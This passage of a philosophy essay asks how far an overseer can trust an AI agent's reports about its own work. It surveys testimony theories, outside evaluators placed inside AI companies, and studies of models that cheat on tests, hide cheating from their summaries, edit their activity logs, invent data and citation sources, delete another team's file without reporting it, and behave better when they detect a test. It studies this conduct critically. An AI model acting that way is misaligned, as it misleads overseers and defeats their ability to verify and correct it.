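One way to weigh a report is to rely on the authority of its source. Magnus thinks that a chatbot can't be an authority because it represents only how people talk, and has no independent connection to what they talk about. He recalls two American lawyers who were fined in 2023 after citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing. Magnus's argument is weaker now that an agent can search a database or run a test, because its reports can depend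 on what it finds. The lawyer's mistake is still worth avoiding, because asking a source whether it has checked something only produces another report.

Style is a worse guide to a report's accuracy than it used to be. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language of a subject along with its content, but a model can learn the language without getting the content right. If its false reports are as well written as its true ones, good writing should not make the overseer more confident in a report.

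Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible, which helps them reject nonsense such as ChatGPT's statement that the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" is named after James, Popper and Lewis. This doesn't help with a report like "All tests pass", which is just as plausible when it is false.

Magnus's most interesting doubts are about what he calls calibration, in which readers test a source on what they already know and then trust it on the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, since it would be a strange coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT could give a pretty good answer about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then wrongly describe the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. The example involves a 2023 model and an obscure topic, but it shows why accuracy on questions an overseer can check may not extend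 to those she can't. A later section discusses this problem.

A reader can also consult several sources and believe only what they agree on. Magnus says that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. By Bayes' rule, whether he is right depends on how much the systems' mistakes overlap. If a second system has the same reporting rates as the 30% agent and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement raises the odds from about 30:1 to about 98:1, and the probability from 0.97 to 0.99. If it overlooks exactly the faults that the agent overlooked, the probability stays at 0.97.

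Magnus admits that readers may have other methods and that his survey doesn't prove chatbots untrustworthy. He endorses a rule adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that we shouldn't trust a chatbot without a reason we can explain clearly. A measured rate of false reports would seem to be such a reason. But Magnus doubts that such figures mean much, because accuracy depends on the model, the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing their models. These are good grounds for distrusting a single figure for chatbots in general, but they don't count against the figure the overseer needs, which is for one version of one model reporting on one kind of task.

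### Can an overseer get enough evidence?

She probably can't get it alone. Suppose she carefully checks 100 of the agent's changes and finds ten faulty ones, three of which it had reported as fine. Her best estimate is that the agent reports 30% of its faulty changes as fine, but ten faulty changes are too few to support that estimate well. By the usual statistical standard, her result is compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. Even if the other figures are exactly right, the probability that a change reported as fine is fine could then be anything from 0.93 to 0.99.

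This is a practical form of the standard objection to reductionism. Fricker concedes that hearers will sometimes lack evidence for trusting a speaker, and her view implies that they then shouldn't believe what he says. That may be too strict for a traveller asking the way to her hotel, but it seems about right for the overseer of a payment system, who surely ought not to approve a change on the word of a source she knows nothing about.

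A better reply is that the overseer doesn't have to collect the evidence herself. An independent testing organisation could plant faults in 200 tasks and count how many the agent reports as fine. If it reports 60 as fine, the true rate of such errors is probably between 24% and 37%, and a report that a task is fine raises the probability that it is to 0.96 or 0.97. Thousands of overseers could use this result, just as drivers rely on fuel gauges that other people tested.

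The overseer may then seem to be relying on testimony again, since she has only the organisation's word for the figure. Strict reductionists would object, but Fricker counts evidence of a speaker's general reliability as independent enough if it doesn't come from that speaker. She says in Oxford University's *Elizabeth Fricker* profile that the evidence may be of a "broad non-specific kind". Sosa also lets people learn from others that an instrument works. So the overseer may use the organisation's figure if she has some reason to think the organisation competent and honest. She should ask how it got the figure, because if it had another copy of the same model mark the results, she may be relying on the agent's judgement after all.

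Institutions can't tell the overseer what proportion of changes to her company's payment system are sound, so the 0.90 has to come from the company's own records. Planted faults may be easier to notice than the ones the agent makes by itself, and planting them doesn't show how often the agent gives a false account of its reasons. Whether an institution vouches for the agent by publishing a figure is a separate question.

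## Whether an AI system, or someone on its behalf, can give assurance

So far the overseer has treated the payment agent as unable to give assurance that what it says is true. Some philosophers think that it can, at least in part. If they are wrong, a person or an organisation might give that assurance on its behalf.

When a human engineer tells an overseer that he changed nothing outside the billing module, he understands what he is saying. He is committed to it, so he ought to defend it if she challenges him and withdraw it if it proves false. He is answerable for it, because other people can hold an error against him and he will mind if they do. He will also still be around if an error turns up a month later. These features usually occur together in people, so philosophers have rarely needed to ask which of them an assurance requires, but an AI agent may have some without the others.

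### Do models assert anything?

Nobody can give an assurance without asserting something. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have made the boldest case that AI models do assert things. They start from everyday observations about chatbots, such as that they answer questions and make suggestions, and they take these descriptions literally. They then rely on the way mental capacities hang together. Whoever answers a question normally knows the answer, and whoever knows a thing believes it. Peter Graham, who examined their case at the UC Irvine conference, describes them as concluding that such chatbots have minds and perform speech acts in the full sense. (A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asserting, promising or warning.)

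The argument is easy to reverse. In a keynote lecture, Schlangen (2025), a linguist at the University of Potsdam, compared two arguments that start from the premise that only persons can assert. The first adds that language models are not persons and concludes that they do not assert. The second adds that they do assert and concludes that they are persons. Schlangen favours the first, and thinks that chatbots produce only "loose talk". Someone who is sure that chatbots have no minds can reply to Cappelen and Dever in the same way, by denying that a chatbot literally answers anything. The overseer observes only that a fitting sentence follows her question, which both sides can accept.

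Yunlong Cao argued at the same conference that attributing a mind to a computer program explains nothing more about its output. Experts could in principle check every step of the program, so the program is the best explanation of what it produces. This conclusion seems hasty. A chess program's code explains why it moved its queen, but so does the fact that the queen was under attack, and only the second explanation helps the opponent.

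### Partway to asserting

Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024) defends a position between these. It gives three reasons to think that chatbots make assertions. Developers tune models to be informative, so part of the output's purpose is arguably to inform people. Models also seem to use language in different modes. A false sentence is an error in an answer about history, but not in a short story the user requested. And models mostly give reasons when challenged, avoid contradicting themselves, and withdraw claims that turn out to be unsupported, as we expect of people who have asserted something.

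Critics object that models don't understand their own sentences, have no beliefs or intentions, can't keep track of what their listeners think, and aren't subject to the norms that govern assertion. Williams and Bayne answer that models partly have what the critics say they lack. A blind person has some grasp of the word "red", and a model could have a partial grasp of it too. On belief, they cite Marks and Tegmark, who experimented on two models from Meta's LLaMA family and found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns could make the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that models probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs.

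Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with a toddler who, asked what she did today, says "zoo!". It is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. They call her remark a proto-assertion, because it has only some features of assertion, or has them only in a limited way. They think chatbots also make proto-assertions, although with a different mix of features. For example, a model probably understands the norms of assertion much better than a toddler does.

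This is a sensible way to think about understanding, which comes in degrees. An agent that can read a failing test, find the cause and fix it understands "all tests pass" well enough for the overseer's purposes. Thinking in degrees helps less with responsibility. Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that anything can be a promise or an assertion "to some degree". For example, if the toddler in fact went to the park, whether her grandmother has a right to complain is not a matter of degree.

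### Could trained honesty stand in for commitment?

Anthropic tries to train its models to speak much as a committed speaker would. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, it asks them to assert only what they believe and to express no more confidence than they have grounds for. They should not tell white lies or mislead people with technically true statements. These rules cover sincere assertions, so a model may still, for example, write a one-sided essay at a user's request. The constitution's standards of good professional work include honesty about what one did and didn't do.

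An agent that followed these rules would tell the overseer that a test had been loosened, as an honest engineer would. This would help the overseer greatly, but an honest agent can still be wrong, for example if its test results are out of date. In Fricker's terms, the rules mostly concern sincerity rather than competence. They also describe Anthropic's aim, and only evidence about a model's behaviour can show how far training has achieved it.

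Perfect honesty would not by itself amount to commitment. A man who has mown his neighbour's lawn every Saturday for years, without ever having agreed to, behaves just as he would if he had promised. His neighbour can plan on it, but she has no right to complain if he stays in bed one Saturday. A model with honest habits is in much the same position. It doesn't matter that its habits came from training, since the engineer's came from his upbringing. The engineer differs from the model because he has also given his word.

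Some writers think we can do without assurance. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, set aside whether AI agents have justified beliefs and propose that people trust them for demonstrated competence, for making claims that others can test, and for good intellectual conduct. This may well be enough to support the overseer's belief, but she can have a reliable source without having anyone's word that what it reports is true. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that models can sometimes count as credible experts but never as credible testifiers of the ordinary kind.

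The constitution may commit Anthropic, even if it doesn't commit the model. Anthropic has said publicly how its models should speak, so people have grounds for complaint if it trains the models to speak otherwise. But it has not promised that any particular report is true.

### Sanctioning a system with many copies

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and it is answerable to the people it deals with, meaning that they can sanction it. Models that developers have tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second.

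According to Williams and Bayne, sanctioning on this account requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how often a model is right, and training on human ratings makes some models sensitive to such judgements. But losing credibility can only be bad for something that has interests. Butlin and Viebahn think that to have interests, a model would probably need to be conscious, or to care about itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to believe that current models meet either condition.

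They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its errors and it responds to them, yet nobody would say that pressing the button punishes it. Williams and Bayne treat the models' mixed result as further evidence of proto-assertion. But the thermometer gets the same mixed result, so Williams and Bayne need their other marks of assertion, such as defending a claim when challenged, to avoid counting its readings as proto-assertions.

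TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, denies that there is anybody to sanction. TsviBT wants people who assert things in public to stake some of their reputation on them, so that others can track how reliable they are on different subjects. TsviBT also wants them to be open to follow-up questions and to let others watch their views change. The essay describes a model's sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Part of this is out of date, because an agent can now answer follow-up questions, run an experiment and correct its own report, but the point about reputation is harder to answer.

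Suppose that one copy of the agent files a false report and stops running when its task ends, while a thousand other copies are still at work for other companies. It is most sensible to count the error against the model's reputation, because the copies have the same dispositions and an error by one is evidence about them all. This makes a model's reputation in one way more informative than a person's, since it can draw on the reports of every copy. An engineer who files five reports a week takes almost four years to reach 1,000, while a thousand copies can file that many in a day.

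Shared dispositions also have a drawback, because three copies that agree may provide no more evidence than one. In one of TsviBT's examples, Carol and Bob both accuse Alice, but each is relying on Eve.

Reputation also discourages people from being careless, but nothing can discourage a copy of an AI model that has stopped running. The developer can retrain the model, but this is more like recalibrating a thermometer than giving an engineer a reason to take more care. Retraining also makes the old record a poorer guide to the model's reliability, because the 1,000 reports in it came from a model that behaved differently.

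A developer might in principle produce a model that cared about its own credibility, and so met Butlin and Viebahn's last condition. It isn't obvious that an overseer should want one. People who fear for their reputations check their work more carefully, but they also hide their mistakes. Unlike a thermometer, such a model would have a motive to conceal its faults. Some developers have instead tried rewarding models for confessing, as the next section describes.

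The copy's short life need not prevent it from giving assurance. A dying man who tells his daughter where he has hidden his will gives her good assurance, though she can never complain to him if the will isn't there. Institutions also pass responsibility from one person to another, as when a new finance director has to answer for accounts that her predecessor signed. A company could likewise have a new copy of the agent read the old log and correct Tuesday's report. But the new copy would have this job only because the company gave it one, and the company, unlike either copy, would last long enough for the overseer to hold it responsible.

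### Speaking through a machine

Perhaps the company makes the assertion and the agent only delivers it. In a model Nickel suggested in 2013, a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour is the one making the request, even though she does the talking. Nickel thought people or companies could be responsible for a machine's speech in the same way, but he allowed that sometimes nobody is.

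Williams and Bayne object that the father decided what his daughter should ask for, whereas nobody decides what a chatbot will say. The idea fits better where an organisation has endorsed a system's output in advance. In their example from Green and Michel, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind each fine even though no officer has seen it. The payment agent isn't speaking on anyone's behalf in this way. Butlin and Viebahn add that a proxy either reads out someone else's words or, given more freedom, makes its own assertions about what that person thinks. The payment agent's developer gave it no script and has no opinion about the overseer's tests that the agent could convey.

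A developer could still accept responsibility for reports it has never seen, by agreeing to pay for the false ones. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 reports are false and each false report costs the customer $2,000. The developer could cover these losses for an average of $60 a report and include that in the price. The overseer would then have someone to complain to if today's report turned out false. But she would have no better reason to believe it, because the developer bases the price on the average error rate and knows nothing about her code. Over time, the arrangement might make reports more accurate, since the developer saves $2,000 for every false report it prevents.

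To vouch for a report in Sparrow and Flenady's sense, a person needs some way of telling how well the machine works. TsviBT would presumably agree. The essay's main complaint is about people who publish a model's text as though they had written it. If they haven't investigated a surprising claim in the text, they don't know enough to publish it, and they can't excuse themselves afterwards by saying that a model wrote it. An overseer is in the same position whenever she passes an agent's report on to her manager, so she may want help from somebody who has examined the model more closely.

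### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work among their staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe models during training, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

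Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access of this kind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplied them with equipment and desks. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic's reason for the scheme is that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are to see the evidence and report their conclusions, which the public is to accept on METR's word.

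METR's first results came from work at Anthropic from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews, without payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and stressed how uncertain this estimate was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had a right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted evidence.

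Readers therefore know that the evidence is missing and roughly how much of it matters, which is far better than removing it without saying so. But on the assurance view, someone who takes a speaker's word can refer challenges back to the speaker, who must then give the grounds for the claim. METR can accept such a challenge but can give only some of the grounds.

OpenAI followed in November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. A Transluce team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with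 OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they do not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

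The attestation rule uses assurance by making OpenAI answerable for what it attests to. An engineer's remark over lunch may be good evidence, but nobody has to answer for it unless the company attests to it. The rule also lets OpenAI keep good evidence out of Apollo's published case by declining to attest to it, and a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined will struggle to know what to conclude. Limits on access may be a bigger obstacle than limits on publication. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the access limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

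Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. METR is funded by donations, and it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Social ties between evaluators and company staff would matter less if outsiders could check the evaluators' work. When the best evidence is secret, readers have to rely more on the evaluators' character, so the criticism is stronger against embedded evaluation than against an ordinary published test.

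### A rate of accuracy, or this report?

None of these evaluators has yet vouched for anything as specific as the overseer's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The further work that METR proposes in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is equally broad, and includes asking whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. A company could do well on all of these assessments and still sell an agent that reports 95% of its faulty changes as fine.

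A bad assessment would be more useful to the overseer than a good one. METR also proposes to examine whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. If METR found such suppression in the model behind her agent, she would have a defeater for many of the agent's reports at once. Evaluators who study a whole company are therefore better placed to give her reasons to doubt her agent's reports than reasons to believe them.

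An organisation that tested the agent with planted faults could vouch for how often the agent's reports are accurate, and the overseer could complain if the organisation had been careless. An evaluator inside the AI company would be better placed to learn of a new version of the model in advance and warn users that the old figure no longer applied. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that tests on a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development or in the procedures around it. Even so, someone who vouches that 97% of reports are accurate has not broken her word if today's report is among the 3% that are inaccurate.

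Someone can vouch for today's report only if they have a check that would have come out differently had the report been false. METR won't read the billing module, but suppose a team at the overseer's own company maintains the kind of software described earlier, which reruns the tests and blocks any report of success that doesn't match the results. That team can assure her that whenever such a report gets through, the tests passed. They can do so without knowing about her change, because the assurance would be wrong only if their software had failed, and they can answer for their software. Their assurance covers only the test results. Neither they nor the company that built the model can give her comparable assurance about the agent's explanation of why it rewrote the refund routine.

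## How accurately AI systems report what they have done

When nobody can check a report, overseers have to judge it by how accurate such reports usually are. They depend on reports most when an agent has broken a rule, because the report may be their only warning. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results on how five models behave after breaking a rule.

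### Asking a model whether it cheated

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model had to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if it was outside the scope of the task or the rules prohibited it. Models cheated without being prompted to, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine they were running on.

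A second language model read the reasoning and actions in each run and flagged any cheating. AISI compared its verdicts with examples that staff had identified by hand, but it may have missed some, so the counts are minimums. They also include failed attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
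|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI then asked the models about their behaviour and whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged an action that AISI counted as cheating, it often said the action was allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

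If a model breaks the rules by looking up an answer online, then reports the lookup but says it was permitted, the overseer can still use the model's account of what it did. She would do better to ask the payment agent which systems it accessed than whether it did anything wrong, because the answer depends less on how the agent interprets its instructions. But she can't count on a complete list, since the models in AISI's test sometimes left out the action itself.

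How much a denial should reassure an overseer depends on how often the model admits to cheating. If GPT-5.6 Sol admitted half of its cheating and never confessed to cheating it hadn't done, a denial would lower the chance that it cheated on a task like AISI's from 12.6% to 6.7%. If it never admitted anything, a denial would leave the chance at 12.6%, yet about 87% of its denials would still be true because it usually doesn't cheat.

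These averages probably understate the risk on tasks that an agent can't complete honestly. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. Failed attempts like this one matter less to an overseer who sees only reported successes, but cheating can be more common among those successes. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. If an agent cheated at that rate and admitted half of it, about 23% of its claims to have passed honestly would be false.

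Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The models also switched from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, so an overseer who wrote such instructions might look for the wrong kind of cheating.

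### Summaries, citations and edited records

Overseers more often read a summary that the agent wrote unprompted than an answer to a direct question. According to the news site Forkast, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol frequently played down or omitted cheating in its summaries for users while calling it cheating in its chain of thought, so misunderstanding can't explain those cases. In 76% of the test runs in which the model continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. METR (2026) also noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but found it reassuring that this had come to light.

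An agent can also mislead by omission. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the safety firm Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose misaligned behaviour, and came with reports on six cases. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes several cases of false reporting. One model, answering questions about companies' earnings, found somebody's exposed access key online and used it to look for the figures. It still couldn't find them, so it made them up. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent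 missing data without saying so. All six cases involved unreleased research models or training runs, so they don't show how often customers' agents behave this way.

In another case, unreleased models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting sites so that they could cite it. A reader who followed the citation would find the data and might take it for independent support. An overseer who checks an agent's sources therefore needs to find out who created them and when.

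Records of an agent's conduct have a similar weakness if the agent can change them. Scientific American reports a separate AISI incident in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The complete log that the payment system's overseer would like to search is much better evidence if the agent can't write to it.

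A false account can even lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct alarm. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to take a shortcut. It cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. When peralice skimmed the runs marked as cheating, the model's descriptions of its solutions made the automatic grader seem mistaken, but the grader was right. The descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences mattered to what the code did. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Still, an overseer needs a better reason than the agent's explanation to discount an alarm from a monitoring program.

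A report can also mislead when the agent conceals nothing, because the agent may overrate its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A model that sincerely thought such work was good enough would report success, so an overseer should ask for the measurements as well as the conclusion.

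### Telling dishonesty from error

An agent can give a false report because it has the facts wrong, or because it writes something other than what it treats as true. If the payment agent's test results are out of date, making the agent rerun the tests before it reports should help. Rerunning them won't help if the agent already has the right results and misstates them.

Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues designed *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They give a model a reason to lie. For example, they might instruct it to act as spokesman for a company with a faulty product, and then have a journalist ask whether the product is safe. Separately, they ask the model neutral questions about the same matter, and if its answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief. They count a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicts this belief,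 and they record evasive answers separately. To measure accuracy, they compare the belief with the truth.

A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but inaccurate. If a model wrongly believed that a product was safe but told a journalist that the product was dangerous, it would be lying, even though its statement was true.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that many lied in roughly 20% to 60% of cases. Larger models tended to be more accurate but no more honest. Newer models weren't always more honest. In 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 was dishonest in 43% of cases on Ren's benchmark, and that its successor, Grok 4.1, was dishonest in 49% when it reasoned before answering.

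Even philosophers who deny that models have beliefs can accept the main finding, which is that many models change their answer when something depends on it. It is less clear that every such case is a lie, since a model told to act as a spokesman may just be playing the part. The benchmark's questions are also mostly about the world, whereas the overseer mainly worries about what her agent did. The pressure in the benchmark comes from the prompt, but nobody has told the payment agent to protect anyone's reputation, so any pressure on it to hide a fault probably comes from its training.

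Tests of honesty are also less informative if models behave differently when they know they are being tested. When peralice added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This experiment tested only cheating on a single task, but a model that responds to such cues might also report more honestly when it recognises a test than it does at work.

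### Training models to confess

As an earlier section described, training for approval can teach an agent to hide its faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI try to avoid this by rewarding honesty directly. After the model finishes its answer, it writes a second report, called a confession, that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, reports whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the original answer.

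Suppose the payment agent loosens a test and earns 1 point because the overseer approves the change. Under ordinary training, admitting this would reduce its reward by 0.7 of a point. If the confession is separate, the agent keeps the point and can earn more by telling the truth. The overseer then learns about the loosened test, but the training still rewards the agent for loosening it.

Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. When the model had lied or left out its failings in the main answer, it often confessed honestly, and the training improved this modestly. Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to include cases in which the model did nothing wrong. If so, the model hid 22% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, but only about 7% if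 it misbehaved in 60%. To judge how far to trust a confession that reports no misbehaviour, an overseer needs to know how often the model misbehaves as well as the 4.4% figure.

Rewarding honest confessions requires a grader that can recognise them. If the grader can't tell that the agent loosened a test, a confession that omits this will score as well as one that includes it. Joglekar and colleagues hope that telling the truth will usually be easier for the model than inventing a consistent story. That is plausible when the model has plainly broken a rule, but less certain when the model can invent good stories. Planting faults in the training tasks would help here too.

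A model also can't confess to something it doesn't recognise as wrong. The models AISI tested often described prohibited actions as allowed, and a model that sincerely believes this will give an honest but inaccurate confession. AISI's results show that half a year after the confession paper, an ordinary question was still not a reliable way to find out whether a leading model had cheated. AISI asked its own question, though, so it didn't test how well OpenAI's procedure would have worked.

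If a company rejected every change that the agent confessed to spoiling, and then trained the next version to avoid rejections, it would be penalizing confession after all. It would be more sensible to use confessions to decide which changes a person should read closely, and to keep the confessions out of the scores used for training.

### Less cheating is not the same as better reporting

Some of the newest models misbehave less. OpenAI found in its own safety tests that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. Faisal reports that Gray Swan measured the rate of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that fool the scoring, at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, so the 0.8% rate is based on very few incidents.

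These figures don't show how often a model admits its misconduct. If an agent cheats on 8 tasks in 1,000 and after every task denies having cheated, 99.2% of its denials are true, but an overseer who already knows how rarely it cheats learns nothing from them. If it began to cheat more on harder tasks, she couldn't tell from its denials.

### What the four views would conclude

On the generous version of the assurance view, a hearer may trust a speaker without evidence only if there is no evidence against the speaker that the hearer ought to have. There is now such evidence against AI agents' accounts of their own conduct. So even if an agent can give assurance, the overseer shouldn't simply take its word that it followed the rules. If it can't, whoever vouches for its reports needs to know how often it hides its failures. A trained confession may be more accurate than an ordinary report,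 but it doesn't mean that anyone has taken responsibility.

For a reliabilist, whether an overseer can gain knowledge from a report depends on which other reports we group it with. If GPT-5.6 Sol always denied cheating, about 87% of its denials on AISI's tasks would be true, which some people would call reliable. But if all the models in Kouremetis's study had claimed to have passed honestly whenever they passed, only 63% of those claims would have been true. The second grouping better fits an overseer looking at a reported success because it includes only claims of success, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

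On the modal safety view, an overseer usually can't know that an agent didn't cheat just from a summary that mentions no cheating. If the agent might well have cheated on a task like this one, and would have written the same summary if it had, her belief could easily have been false. It is harder to say whether she can know this about an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time, because defenders of the view disagree about how to measure "easily". A log that the agent can't alter would help more than a lower rate of cheating, since she would then be misled only if the log had also failed.

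On the evidential view, an agent's admission that it cheated is usually strong evidence, because an agent rarely has much to gain by confessing to cheating that it didn't do. Confession training could weaken this evidence if it made models confess to harmless things. A denial deserves only as much weight as the agent's record of admitting its cheating supports, which in AISI's tests was not very much.

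Known misreporting probably doesn't give the overseer a defeater for everything the agent writes, but the defeater covers more than reports about conduct. In most of the cases above, the agent had broken a rule or failed to do what somebody asked, and an accurate report would have made its work look worse. The invented earnings figures fit this pattern, although they were reports about the world. An agent might write "All tests pass" or "I changed nothing outside the billing module" to hide a failure, so she has some reason to doubt either claim until she has checked it or has good figures on how accurately this agent reports on this kind of task. She has much less reason to doubt a report that a test failed.

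She is in a worse position if she catches the agent in a false statement about this job. From the general rates, she knew only that some runs are bad, and now she knows that this is probably one of them. AISI found that models sometimes cheated in more than one way in a single run. She should therefore stop relying on the rest of the report, including parts she would reasonably have believed before she caught the false statement.

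## Whether AI explanations describe the reasoning behind an answer

The agent explained the refund rewrite by saying that the old routine lost a cent on split payments. The overseer can treat this explanation as an argument that the routine needed rewriting, or as a report of what led the agent to rewrite it.

Suppose a customer split a $10.00 payment across three cards and the old routine refunded $3.33 to each. The customer got back only $9.99, so the routine had a fault worth fixing, regardless of who pointed it out or why. But the agent may have rewritten the routine for another reason. Perhaps a test kept failing, rewriting the routine was the quickest way to make it pass, and the agent noticed the lost cent afterwards.

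A published proof likewise shows that a theorem is true without recording how the mathematician found it. The overseer mostly needs a good argument to decide whether this change is correct, but she needs an accurate report of the agent's reasoning to predict what it will do next. She might let an agent work on the tax module if it rewrites code to fix faults, but not if it does so to get rid of failing tests.

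Arguments can mislead too, because their author chooses what to include. The agent might not mention that its new routine fails for yen, which has no cents. Unless the overseer would notice such an omission herself, she has to trust the agent. A later section discusses whether a second system arguing the other side would help.

An explanation can also be a bad argument for a correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that models often give correct answers to school mathematics problems after invalid reasoning, especially when the problems are harder. If the written steps don't lead to the answer, something else probably produced it.

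### Planting a hint

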